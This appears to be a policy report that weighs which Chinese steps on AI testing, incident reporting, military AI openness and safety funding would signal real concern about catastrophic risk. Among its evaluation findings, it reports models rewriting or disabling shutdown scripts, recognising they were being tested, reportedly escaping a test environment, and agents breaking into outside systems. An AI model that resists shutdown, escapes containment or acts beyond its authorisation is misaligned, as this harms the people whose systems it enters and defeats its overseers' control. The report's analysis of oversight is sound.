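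Chinese companies' record has improved in the past few months. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but the red-line categories in its new risk policy draw on the Shanghai framework. Its future model cards are to state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, according to ChinaTechNews, though it does not promise to release its full analyses for the most capable models. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on the risks of its open-weight models in September, and Tencent had two outside companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, review its Hy4 model, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. If the Chinese government wanted binding tests, it could now build on some practical experience, but Chinese law did not require these companies to hire testers.

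### What outside tests have found

Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in late November 2026, is the test most directly relevant to loss of control. It covered five risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the work but agreed not to revise or block the findings. Concordia AI judged that the model had only a limited ability to replicate itself or deceive its developers, and that the August version was substantially safer than the one released in April.

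But in the test mentioned above, V4 Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. The first figure matters more for an open-weight model. Concordia AI itself warned that a skilled user could get round the improvements. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so neither figure predicts how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

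Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without money or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The group noted that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same awareness in several leading Chinese and Western models, dnoticias.pt reports.

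Foreign governments have tested Chinese models too. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026, with publication of the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities, which CAISI (2026) updated in August. The institutes used two tests:

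- **Exploiting flaws in software.** The model had to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.
- **Attacking a simulated company network.** The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven of theirs.

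Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. They called the results preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests. The simulated network also had no defenders.

Separately, the American security firm Frontier Security reported in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). This claim is often attributed to the British institute, but the joint assessment does not mention an escape, and in late November it was still the only entry on Kimi K3 in AISI's list of publications. Ding and Anderson add that the model did not try to attack other companies' websites, unlike American models in similar incidents.

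### When a testing rule would show concern

The results above show that whether a model passes can depend heavily on the details of the rule. Suppose China banned the release of any model that could complete the simulated network attack. Kimi K3 would have failed if one success in ten attempts were enough to block release, but would have passed easily if the limit were five. Luck would matter even under the stricter rule. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of failing all ten attempts and so passing the test, and a developer that could repeat the test until it got a good result would soon pass. The results of the shutdown tests depend just as much on their design. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would fail a limit of 10 per cent if it received only a warning, but pass if its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

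So whoever chooses the tests largely decides whether the rule ever stops anything. A rule that never does so costs very little. On the invented scale used throughout, suppose that running the tests costs 0.5 and that stopping the launch of a national champion, a company that the state promotes as a symbol of Chinese technology, costs 8. If the limits are so loose that officials expect to stop a leading model only 5 per cent of the time, the expected cost of the rule is

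0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9.

Foreign praise alone is worth 3, so a government that is only positioning itself would pass this law. It would refuse if the expected cost rose above its limit of 4, which happens when the chance of a stopped launch exceeds about 44 per cent. No government is likely to write such a strict law at the outset, so passing the law is weak evidence of concern. Better evidence comes when a leading model fails its tests and officials have to decide whether to stop the launch. Stopping it costs 8, which a concerned government will accept, while one that is only positioning itself will more likely find a reason to test again.

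The text of the law can still show whether its drafters expected it to constrain developers. It should name the dangerous abilities and loss-of-control behaviours that developers have to test for, and specify the test conditions and the number of attempts. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the tests should be run without the provider's safeguards. The law should also cover models that a company uses only internally. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer during a safety exercise, so a check just before public release would have come too late. For China, covering internal models would mean letting inspectors into projects that may matter to the state, and a government that only wanted to appear concerned would gain little from that.

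An independent tester matters because under a voluntary arrangement, such as DeepSeek's with Concordia AI, a developer that dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. If a public body assigned testers and collected their fees from the industry, testers would no longer be under pressure to please developers, though the state could still pressure them. Publishing the results would expose some of that state pressure, because foreign institutes could repeat the tests on any open-weight model and compare the figures. Chinese officials could then expect embarrassment if a model they had passed did badly abroad.

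Stopping a launch because a model failed such a test would be the strongest evidence, but officials can stop launches for many reasons. In November 2020, regulators suspended the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in public. The case shows that Beijing will accept a large loss to discipline a leading company, so a halted AI launch might also be a punishment. A published test result, and permission to launch once the developer has fixed the fault, would suggest that safety was the reason.

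China gives up less by restricting a product that no leading Chinese company owns. After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly limited its use in state enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a small, real case of an AI system departing from its user's intentions. But officials gave data security as their reason for the limits, which did little harm to Chinese AI developers.

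If a testing law blocked no releases for two years, its limits might be too loose, or developers might be fixing their models before submitting them, as a good law would lead them to do. Delayed launches, second submissions and models that lose a dangerous ability just before release would all suggest that developers take the tests seriously. China could make this visible to outsiders by requiring every developer to report failed first attempts, without naming the model.

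China would go further than some of its rivals if it gave officials this power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and both rely mainly on disclosure. The European Union's code of practice asks providers to define levels of risk before they put a model on the market. A Chinese law that only copied one of these would be weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because it would be an easy way for China to look responsible.

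### Reporting accidents

Testing before release will not catch everything, particularly when models can tell they are being tested. How a government handles accidents is therefore another signal of its concern, and the US-China incident channel may provide one. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the channel one sentence, separate from the Dialogue. The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese account of the November summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

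Analysts who spoke to VOA had different accidents in mind. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Reporting unexpected behaviour in research would show more concern, because China would have to disclose things that nobody abroad would otherwise learn. If only serious harm counts, the two governments will mostly discuss events that the victims have already noticed.

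Neither government can notify the other of incidents that its own companies do not report to it. Triolo says that both would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying the other side, probably with technical staff to run the channel. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules already require some incident reporting, but they consider emergency preparedness underdeveloped and recommend a dedicated channel between frontier developers and the authorities. The emergency guidelines sort incidents into ten categories taken from an existing security standard. An incident in which a model disables its monitoring inside a laboratory but harms nobody may not fit any of them well.

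Deadlines are a simple way to judge whether a reporting duty is serious. SB 53 allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That provision would be especially useful in China, where local officials and managers have strong reasons to hide bad news from their superiors. In 2003, officials in Beijing concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic for weeks, and the health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts.

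Joining the channel reveals almost nothing about China's motives, because a government that receives a warning learns about a danger, and perhaps about an American company's weaknesses, without giving anything up. Reporting an accident of its own would reveal more, because doing so could hurt China. If a Chinese AI agent had broken into foreign computers, the victims could demand compensation, and American officials would have a new argument for chip controls. The report would also reveal what the model could do and embarrass the company that built it.

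Secrecy makes the signal clearer because a confidential admission earns Beijing no public praise. If the admission costs 3 on the invented scale, only the concerned government will make it, whereas public praise worth 3 would lead the positioning government to make it too. But only the American officials who receive a confidential admission can see it. To give outsiders some evidence, the two governments could publish how many notices each had sent in a year.

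China would give the strongest evidence of concern by reporting an accident that had not crossed its border and that American intelligence was unlikely to discover, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment in Hangzhou. If an AI agent is already inside an American hospital's network, Washington will probably find out anyway, and reporting it early mainly limits the damage to relations. It also matters whether the report contains enough technical detail for the United States to look for the same fault in its own systems.

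Some foreign organisations have already made admissions of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked outside websites, and AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that others rely on. The British government published this even though its institute, AISI, exists to prevent such accidents. Kimi K3's reported escape, by contrast, became public through an American firm.

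DeepSeek came closest to an admission when it paid for the report on V4 Pro and gave up the right to suppress it. The company must have known that the report might show shutdown resistance and that foreign critics would use such a finding. Accepting that risk is better evidence about DeepSeek than any pledge it has signed, but no ministry made that decision. The state would be taking a comparable step if the planning commission or the internet regulator published an account of an accident at a Chinese laboratory, naming the developer and explaining what had failed.

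## Openness about military uses of AI

Civilian testing rules and incident reports would probably not cover AI systems that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), run on their own networks. Foreigners learn about such systems mostly from research papers, procurement notices and parades. In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had described in papers how they adapted an open-weight model from Meta to help analyse intelligence. Beijing could tell other governments more, but it would give up military secrets while preparing for a possible war over Taiwan.

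### Military uses that could cause a catastrophe

Public debate focuses on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). A drone that destroys the wrong lorry may kill innocent people, but it does not cause harm on a mass scale.

Using AI in nuclear command is far more dangerous. An AI system could search radar and satellite data for signs of an attack and advise leaders how to respond. If it raised a false alarm, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

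Autonomous weapons could also start a larger war by reacting to one another. Suppose Chinese and American drone boats in the Taiwan Strait both have orders to return fire. One misreads a radar contact and shoots, the other side's boats fire back, and dozens are fighting before any officer understands what happened. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable", and two opposing sets would be harder to predict than one.

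Among military uses of AI, use of the most capable general-purpose models is the most closely linked to loss of control. A military might remove a model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and connect it to networks that no civilian regulator can inspect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were part of a safety exercise, and military agents could start with better hacking tools.

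### China's record before Shenzhen

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Three of Xi's rivals, the United States, Britain and France, had already made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still interpret the warning data and recommend a response. The American commitment of 2022 is broader, and keeps a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

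China's conduct at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) fits the same pattern. In The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, it attended but did not endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action", which about 60 countries supported. The blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, which is close to the American wording. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, China again declined to sign, but this refusal is less informative because the United States also declined.

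At the United Nations, China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. Its position paper listed five characteristics of such weapons:

- enough force to kill
- no human control at any point in the task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing
- the ability to learn and expand its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations"

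The last of these describes loss of control more exactly than anything in Xi's speeches. However, the ban would apparently have covered only weapons with all five characteristics, which no army would want. A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys an order to return would have remained legal. The ban would therefore have required the PLA to give up almost nothing. When 152 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, China abstained.

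China sounded more open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons at the UN weapons conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for such a protocol, but does not specify which of the two China expressed. China was not among the seven countries, led by states such as Austria and Brazil, that proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

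The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status by 2028. The Americans were reluctant too. RBC-Ukraine reports that in September the American and Russian delegations had removed from a UN draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. With Russia and the United States resisting, China could support a protocol without much risk of having to obey one. Publicly pressing Russia to give way would have been a better sign of concern, because China would have risked annoying a partner.

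### The Shenzhen understanding

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American version comes mainly from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". A commander could break the first of these rules without breaking the last, for instance by letting a single drone choose a target.

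Xinhua's Chinese account has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi called, much as he had in September, for guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control. It does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone. The word for the risks is again *anquan*, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates as "safety" and Xinhua's English version translates as "security".

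| Question | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Did both leaders agree? | Yes | Gives the words as Xi's |
| Does it cover military use? | Yes | No mention |
| Which decisions need a person? | "Any", then only "major" ones | Not specified |
| What counts as human involvement? | Not defined | Not defined |
| Who would check? | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Other American statements only partly support Bessent. The US delegation in Geneva said only that Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Trump announced "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but when NBC asked him what the minimum limits would be, he replied that the leaders had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described and Xinhua may have left it out, but Beijing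 has not confirmed it.

The missing definitions matter because a person can be "involved" without deciding much. A PLA officer who approved every recommendation an AI made would satisfy Bessent's wording. Bot Mutiny cites press investigations that found the US military aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers shared that work, each would have three minutes per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

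The two governments may still put a commitment in writing. Xinhua reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". If the plan specified which decisions a person, not an AI, must make, Beijing would at least have confirmed a rule that others could hold it to.

### Why a promise of human control costs so little

Xi has reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches that have nothing to do with catastrophic AI risk. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, and since 2023 he has removed many senior officers, including leaders of the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. A leader who distrusts his own generals is unlikely to let software make launch decisions. He therefore probably gave up almost nothing by making the promise in Lima, and he gained credit as a responsible nuclear power. If an analyst thought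 a concerned government had a 95 per cent chance of making the promise, and one that was only positioning itself had an 85 per cent chance, the promise would raise a 30 per cent estimate of concern to only 32 per cent.

A promise to require human approval for the use of conventional weapons could put China at a military disadvantage, since an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. But China would face this disadvantage only if it kept the promise, and outsiders would have great difficulty telling whether it did. The same drone can fly with or without an operator, and a software update may be enough to switch between the two.

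### The comparison with no first use

China has made a similar promise about nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. When it tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances.

Many American analysts discount this pledge because China could abandon it during a crisis and nobody could enforce it. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, but East German documents that came to light after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Analysts also point to ambiguities, such as whether China would consider itself bound if American conventional missiles destroyed part of its nuclear force. China's growing arsenal has made them more sceptical. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024, up from a little over 200 in 2020,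 and it expects China to be able to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land.

Defenders reply that for decades China built the kind of force the pledge implied. It kept a small arsenal, stored most warheads away from their missiles, and trained its crews to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear strike. This made its weapons more vulnerable to a surprise attack, a risk that a government planning to strike first would not have needed to take. Some add that more silos and quicker warning could protect China's ability to retaliate, now that American missile defences and precision weapons have improved.

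The strongest argument for trusting China's no-first-use pledge is about its warheads and missiles. Outsiders could observe some of these, and in 2021 they photographed the new silos from space. They have nothing similar to observe for a promise to keep humans in control of AI, so that promise deserves less trust than no first use unless China adds something that foreigners can see.

Under a launch-on-warning policy, an AI system could mistake a satellite launch for an American attack and lead Chinese leaders to use nuclear weapons first while believing that they were retaliating. Millions of people could die even though a human had made the decision, as Xi promised in Lima. China could reduce this danger by keeping AI out of its early warning system or by returning to a policy of waiting for confirmed explosions before retaliating. Waiting would be a major sacrifice for a military that fears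 losing its missiles on the ground.

### Five steps, from cheap to expensive

Beijing could make its promise more credible by telling foreigners more about its forces. The costs in the table use the same invented scale as the rest of the report.

| Step | What Beijing would reveal | What the United States already makes public | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy on autonomy in weapons | When a person must approve an attack | A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 | 0.5 |
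| Describe how weapons are tested and approved | Which offices decide, and which trials a weapon must pass | The approval procedure, and annual reports on weapons tests | 2 |
| Hold regular talks between the militaries | How officers interpret the rules | Budget requests, strategies and many contracts | 3 |
| Give notice of major tests | The date, place and type of test | Warnings to ships and aircraft, and announcements of many missile tests | 4.5 |
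| Invite observers | How units use the systems | Some exercises, with foreign guests | 8 |

A published policy would reveal little, because Beijing could write it in general terms. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise without approving every shot. It also requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons before development and again before use. A Chinese policy would be better evidence of concern if it were stricter than the American one on some point, such as forbidding AI systems to recommend a nuclear launch.

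A description of testing is more useful, since it lets foreigners judge whether the PLA looks for the right failures. It might cover, for instance, whether testers check that a drone swarm still obeys after an enemy jams its radio. China publishes nothing comparable to the yearly reports of the Pentagon's testing office, which assess individual weapons and often describe their faults. The American example became less impressive in 2025, when the Pentagon cut that office's staff by about half. A government can also be open about its military AI without being cautious. Frudd reports, for example, that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

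Beijing could hold talks on military AI without revealing much in any one meeting, but keeping them going would mean giving up a way of showing displeasure. It has often cancelled military contacts over Taiwan. It did so in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and restored them only after a summit in November 2023. Meetings about military AI that continued after the next large American arms sale to Taiwan would be much better evidence of concern than a publicized first meeting.

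Announcing military AI tests in advance would help foreign intelligence agencies, which could move satellites and ships into position to observe them. China already gives notice of some missile launches. It has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But an army can run many of its most important AI tests in a simulator, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if Beijing announced its drone exercises and left out its trials of a command system.

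Inviting foreign observers to military exercises would reveal the most. Observers could see whether an operator approves each attack in an exercise, but not whether the same software would wait for approval in a war. They would learn more if they could choose when to cut a drone unit's communications and see how it responded. The United States would find it hard to return the invitation because a 1999 law limits what its armed forces may show the PLA. A Chinese offer that did not depend on an American one would therefore be a strong signal, though little could be inferred if China refused to make one.

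Even the costly steps may reduce the danger less than a serious testing law would. If these steps were worth only a third as much to each government as those in the original example, the concerned government would accept a cost of up to 5 and the positioning government up to about 3.3. Both would publish a policy, describe their testing and hold talks. Only the concerned government would give notice of tests, and neither would invite observers.

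### Fear of war or fear of AI

Even if Beijing had taken several of these steps, a sceptic could doubt that it worried about advanced AI, because governments feared accidental war long before they feared losing control of AI. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that could cause a nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system that was not AI in any modern sense reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A leadership that knew this history might insist on human control of nuclear weapons without worrying that an AI model could copy itself out of a laboratory.

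The objection is largely right about the Lima statement and notice of missile tests. It is weaker where AI itself creates the danger, as when two drone swarms fight faster than officers can follow. Concern about such a fight is concern about people losing control of AI systems, even if the systems are simple and the loss lasts only an hour. But this concern does not show that Beijing fears a very capable model that resists being switched off.

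Xinhua's sentence is vague, but in one respect it is more relevant to that fear than Bessent's version, because Xi spoke of keeping AI in general under human control, whereas Bessent spoke of military decisions. A Chinese military rule would need Xi's broad scope and the kind of detail Bessent attempted. It could keep general-purpose models out of nuclear command networks, restrict their use in cyberattacks, and require units to show that they can shut down an AI agent during an operation. A government worried only about false alarms would have little reason to require the shutdown test.

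## Paying for safety research at scale

A shutdown test is only as reliable as the research behind it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI agent will stop when told to. China could fund much more research on such problems. Because the expense would be small for the state, a large budget alone would be weak evidence of its motives.

### What China spends now

There is no public figure for China's spending on AI safety research, and there does not seem to be an official total for its public spending on AI either. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, funds a great deal of AI work, but it is unclear how much of that work concerns safety.

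The best substitute for spending figures is the consultancy Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier models over six months. The count had risen to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 in about two years, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. Chinese researchers are clearly doing more of this work, but the counts don't measure spending, because a paper may come from a large team or from one doctoral student.

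Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed body that helped write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, co-authored about one in ten of the papers. It has a dedicated safety programme but also builds the InternLM models, so even its full accounts might not show what it spends on safety. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* finds that other large state-backed institutions also do safety research alongside other work, and that none of them works mainly on safety. It also says that independent safety groups have "basically no money".

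Beijing and Shanghai have also set up AI safety institutes. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, appears to test Chinese models. Neither institute seems to have a public budget.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest equivalent to a national safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to institutes such as Britain's AISI.

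CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government institute CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation among its members. Another member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which promotes industry and has little connection to AI. The Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not on the list.

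Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. An October 2026 ChinaTalk essay likewise describes a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere.

The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several members do. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the World AI Conference's first conference-wide session on AI safety in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues add that Chinese companies updated their safety commitments there. A year later, the association held a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure,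 described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" for English readers and after it for Chinese readers. Singer and colleagues think the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government backs the association mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. Since Beijing has apparently paid for little more than the launch, CnAISDA is weak evidence of official concern.

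### What "at scale" would mean

Beijing could announce a large sum for AI safety while funding little or no research on loss of control if it counted regulatory compliance work as safety spending. Vendors already sell companies help with the compulsory registration of AI services, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and more than 6,000 companies are on the government's list.

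A useful definition of "at scale" therefore needs three measures. The thresholds are round numbers, and an analyst could reasonably choose others.

| Measure | Threshold | What is known about China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public AI spending | 1 per cent | No figure |
| Share of compute | 1 per cent of the country's advanced chips | No figure |
| Researchers working mainly on loss of control or dangerous capabilities | 1,000 | No count, but 28 key groups publish on frontier safety |

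If each of the 28 groups had ten people (an invented and probably generous figure) working full time on these two subjects, China would have 280. That excludes people who work on keeping chatbots from criticising the Party or inventing facts. Some Chinese researchers certainly qualify. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, mentions papers on measuring how well AI agents can copy themselves and on making protein-design models safer.

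Research on loss of control is the most likely to be underfunded. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The newsletter also describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

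Foreign spending gives some idea of what is normal. Britain set up AISI with £50 million a year, about $68 million, and by June 2025 it had more than 100 full-time staff. The United States had committed $11 million to the international network of safety institutes, though deep cuts to its foreign aid agency put $3.8 million of this in doubt. Private donors in the West give more. ChinaTalk estimates their AI safety funding at $250 million to $600 million a year and expects well over $1 billion in 2027.

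### What 1 per cent would buy

The closest thing to a national figure for public AI spending in China is the plan to invest two trillion yuan in data centres over five years, or 400 billion yuan a year. One per cent of that annual amount is 4 billion yuan, or about $590 million.

The programme would pay for almost nine institutes with AISI's budget. With AISI's ratio of staff to budget, they would employ about 900 people, and lower Chinese salaries would allow them to hire more. China would be spending about as much as all Western donors together, by the highest of ChinaTalk's estimates. Yet the programme would take about one yuan in every 7,500 of the government's general budget, which is close to 30 trillion yuan a year.

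The plan is an imperfect base for this estimate because it leaves out research grants and city subsidies, and some of the money may come from state-owned companies. Using a single city's spending gives a much smaller figure. Shenzhen has committed 4.5 billion yuan to digital and technology projects, with AI as a priority, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. One per cent of that is 45 million yuan, roughly a tenth of AISI's yearly budget.

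Cities could also pay for safety work through the vouchers they already give AI companies. In March 2025, Shenzhen gave about 40 companies vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan for training models. A development zone in Beijing issues 100 million yuan a year in vouchers that refund 30 per cent of a company's computing costs. Either could reserve a tenth of its vouchers for tests of dangerous capabilities without a new law or agency.

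### Why a large budget proves little

Research money is a sunk cost, and 4 billion yuan is a modest one. Suppose it costs Beijing 1 on the invented scale and foreign praise alone is worth 3. Both a concerned government and a positioning one would then fund the research, even if it achieved nothing. If an analyst thought a concerned government had a 70 per cent chance of announcing the funding and a positioning one had a 50 per cent chance, the announcement would raise a 30 per cent estimate of concern to only 38 per cent.

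Much safety research also improves products. A method that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files protects the customer and helps Alibaba sell agents. Companies would pay for some of this work anyway, so state money for it may be an industrial subsidy. Testing whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, or removing information about pathogens from its training data, is much less profitable. A list of funded projects would therefore be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than a spending total, because an analyst could exclude projects with clear commercial value.

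A government that wanted only praise would spend no more on safety research than it needed to earn that praise. Funding increases in later years, after the summits were over and foreign press coverage had faded, would therefore be better evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk than the first announcement.

### Chips cost more than cash

Money is plentiful in Beijing, but Chinese industry is still working around a shortage of chips, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. One per cent of the 1.12 million advanced chips that Epoch AI attributes to China would be about 11,200. If each were as fast as an H100 and researchers used 40 per cent of their capacity, they could provide enough computing power each year for seven training runs as large as the biggest Chinese run so far.

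Chips given to safety researchers would be unavailable to Alibaba, DeepSeek or another developer, which could not easily replace them. A government that cared only about winning the AI race would be reluctant to divert them, but one worried about catastrophic risk would have a practical reason to do so, since researchers who study shutdown resistance need to run large models many thousands of times.

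If Beijing gave Shanghai AI Laboratory 11,200 chips for safety work, the laboratory could train the next InternLM model on them instead, so outsiders would have to know how it used them. A public record of projects and the chip-hours each one used would make diversion harder to hide.

### Published results, critics and foreign partners

An analyst would learn more about Beijing's concern from three conditions on the money than from its amount. Each condition would require Beijing to give up some control over what people say about Chinese AI.

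The first is open publication. If a state laboratory reported that a named Chinese model had resisted shutdown, it would embarrass a company that the state promotes. The laboratory could publish the scores and leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers gain citations and prestige from publishing, so favorable results are weak evidence of official concern about the risk. Unflattering results would show that officials were willing to reveal a fault at the expense of a good reputation.

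Paying critics would be more surprising. China's Charity Law puts charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership. A separate 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but within a few years of the 2016 law were getting the same share from Chinese sources.

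Chinese donors are unlikely to fund a safety group that wants to criticise AI companies. Companies gave 77 per cent of China's charitable donations in 2023, compared with 7 per cent in the United States, and most of the money goes to causes such as health and education. The state could support such a group with a multi-year grant, a guarantee that it may publish, and access to models that their developers would rather keep private. It could also let approved safety groups take foreign money. This would cost almost nothing in yuan, but the Party would be loosening a rule that it wrote to limit foreign influence. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would probably refuse to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. Permission would therefore be strong evidence that Beijing is concerned, though a refusal would be only weak evidence that it isn't.

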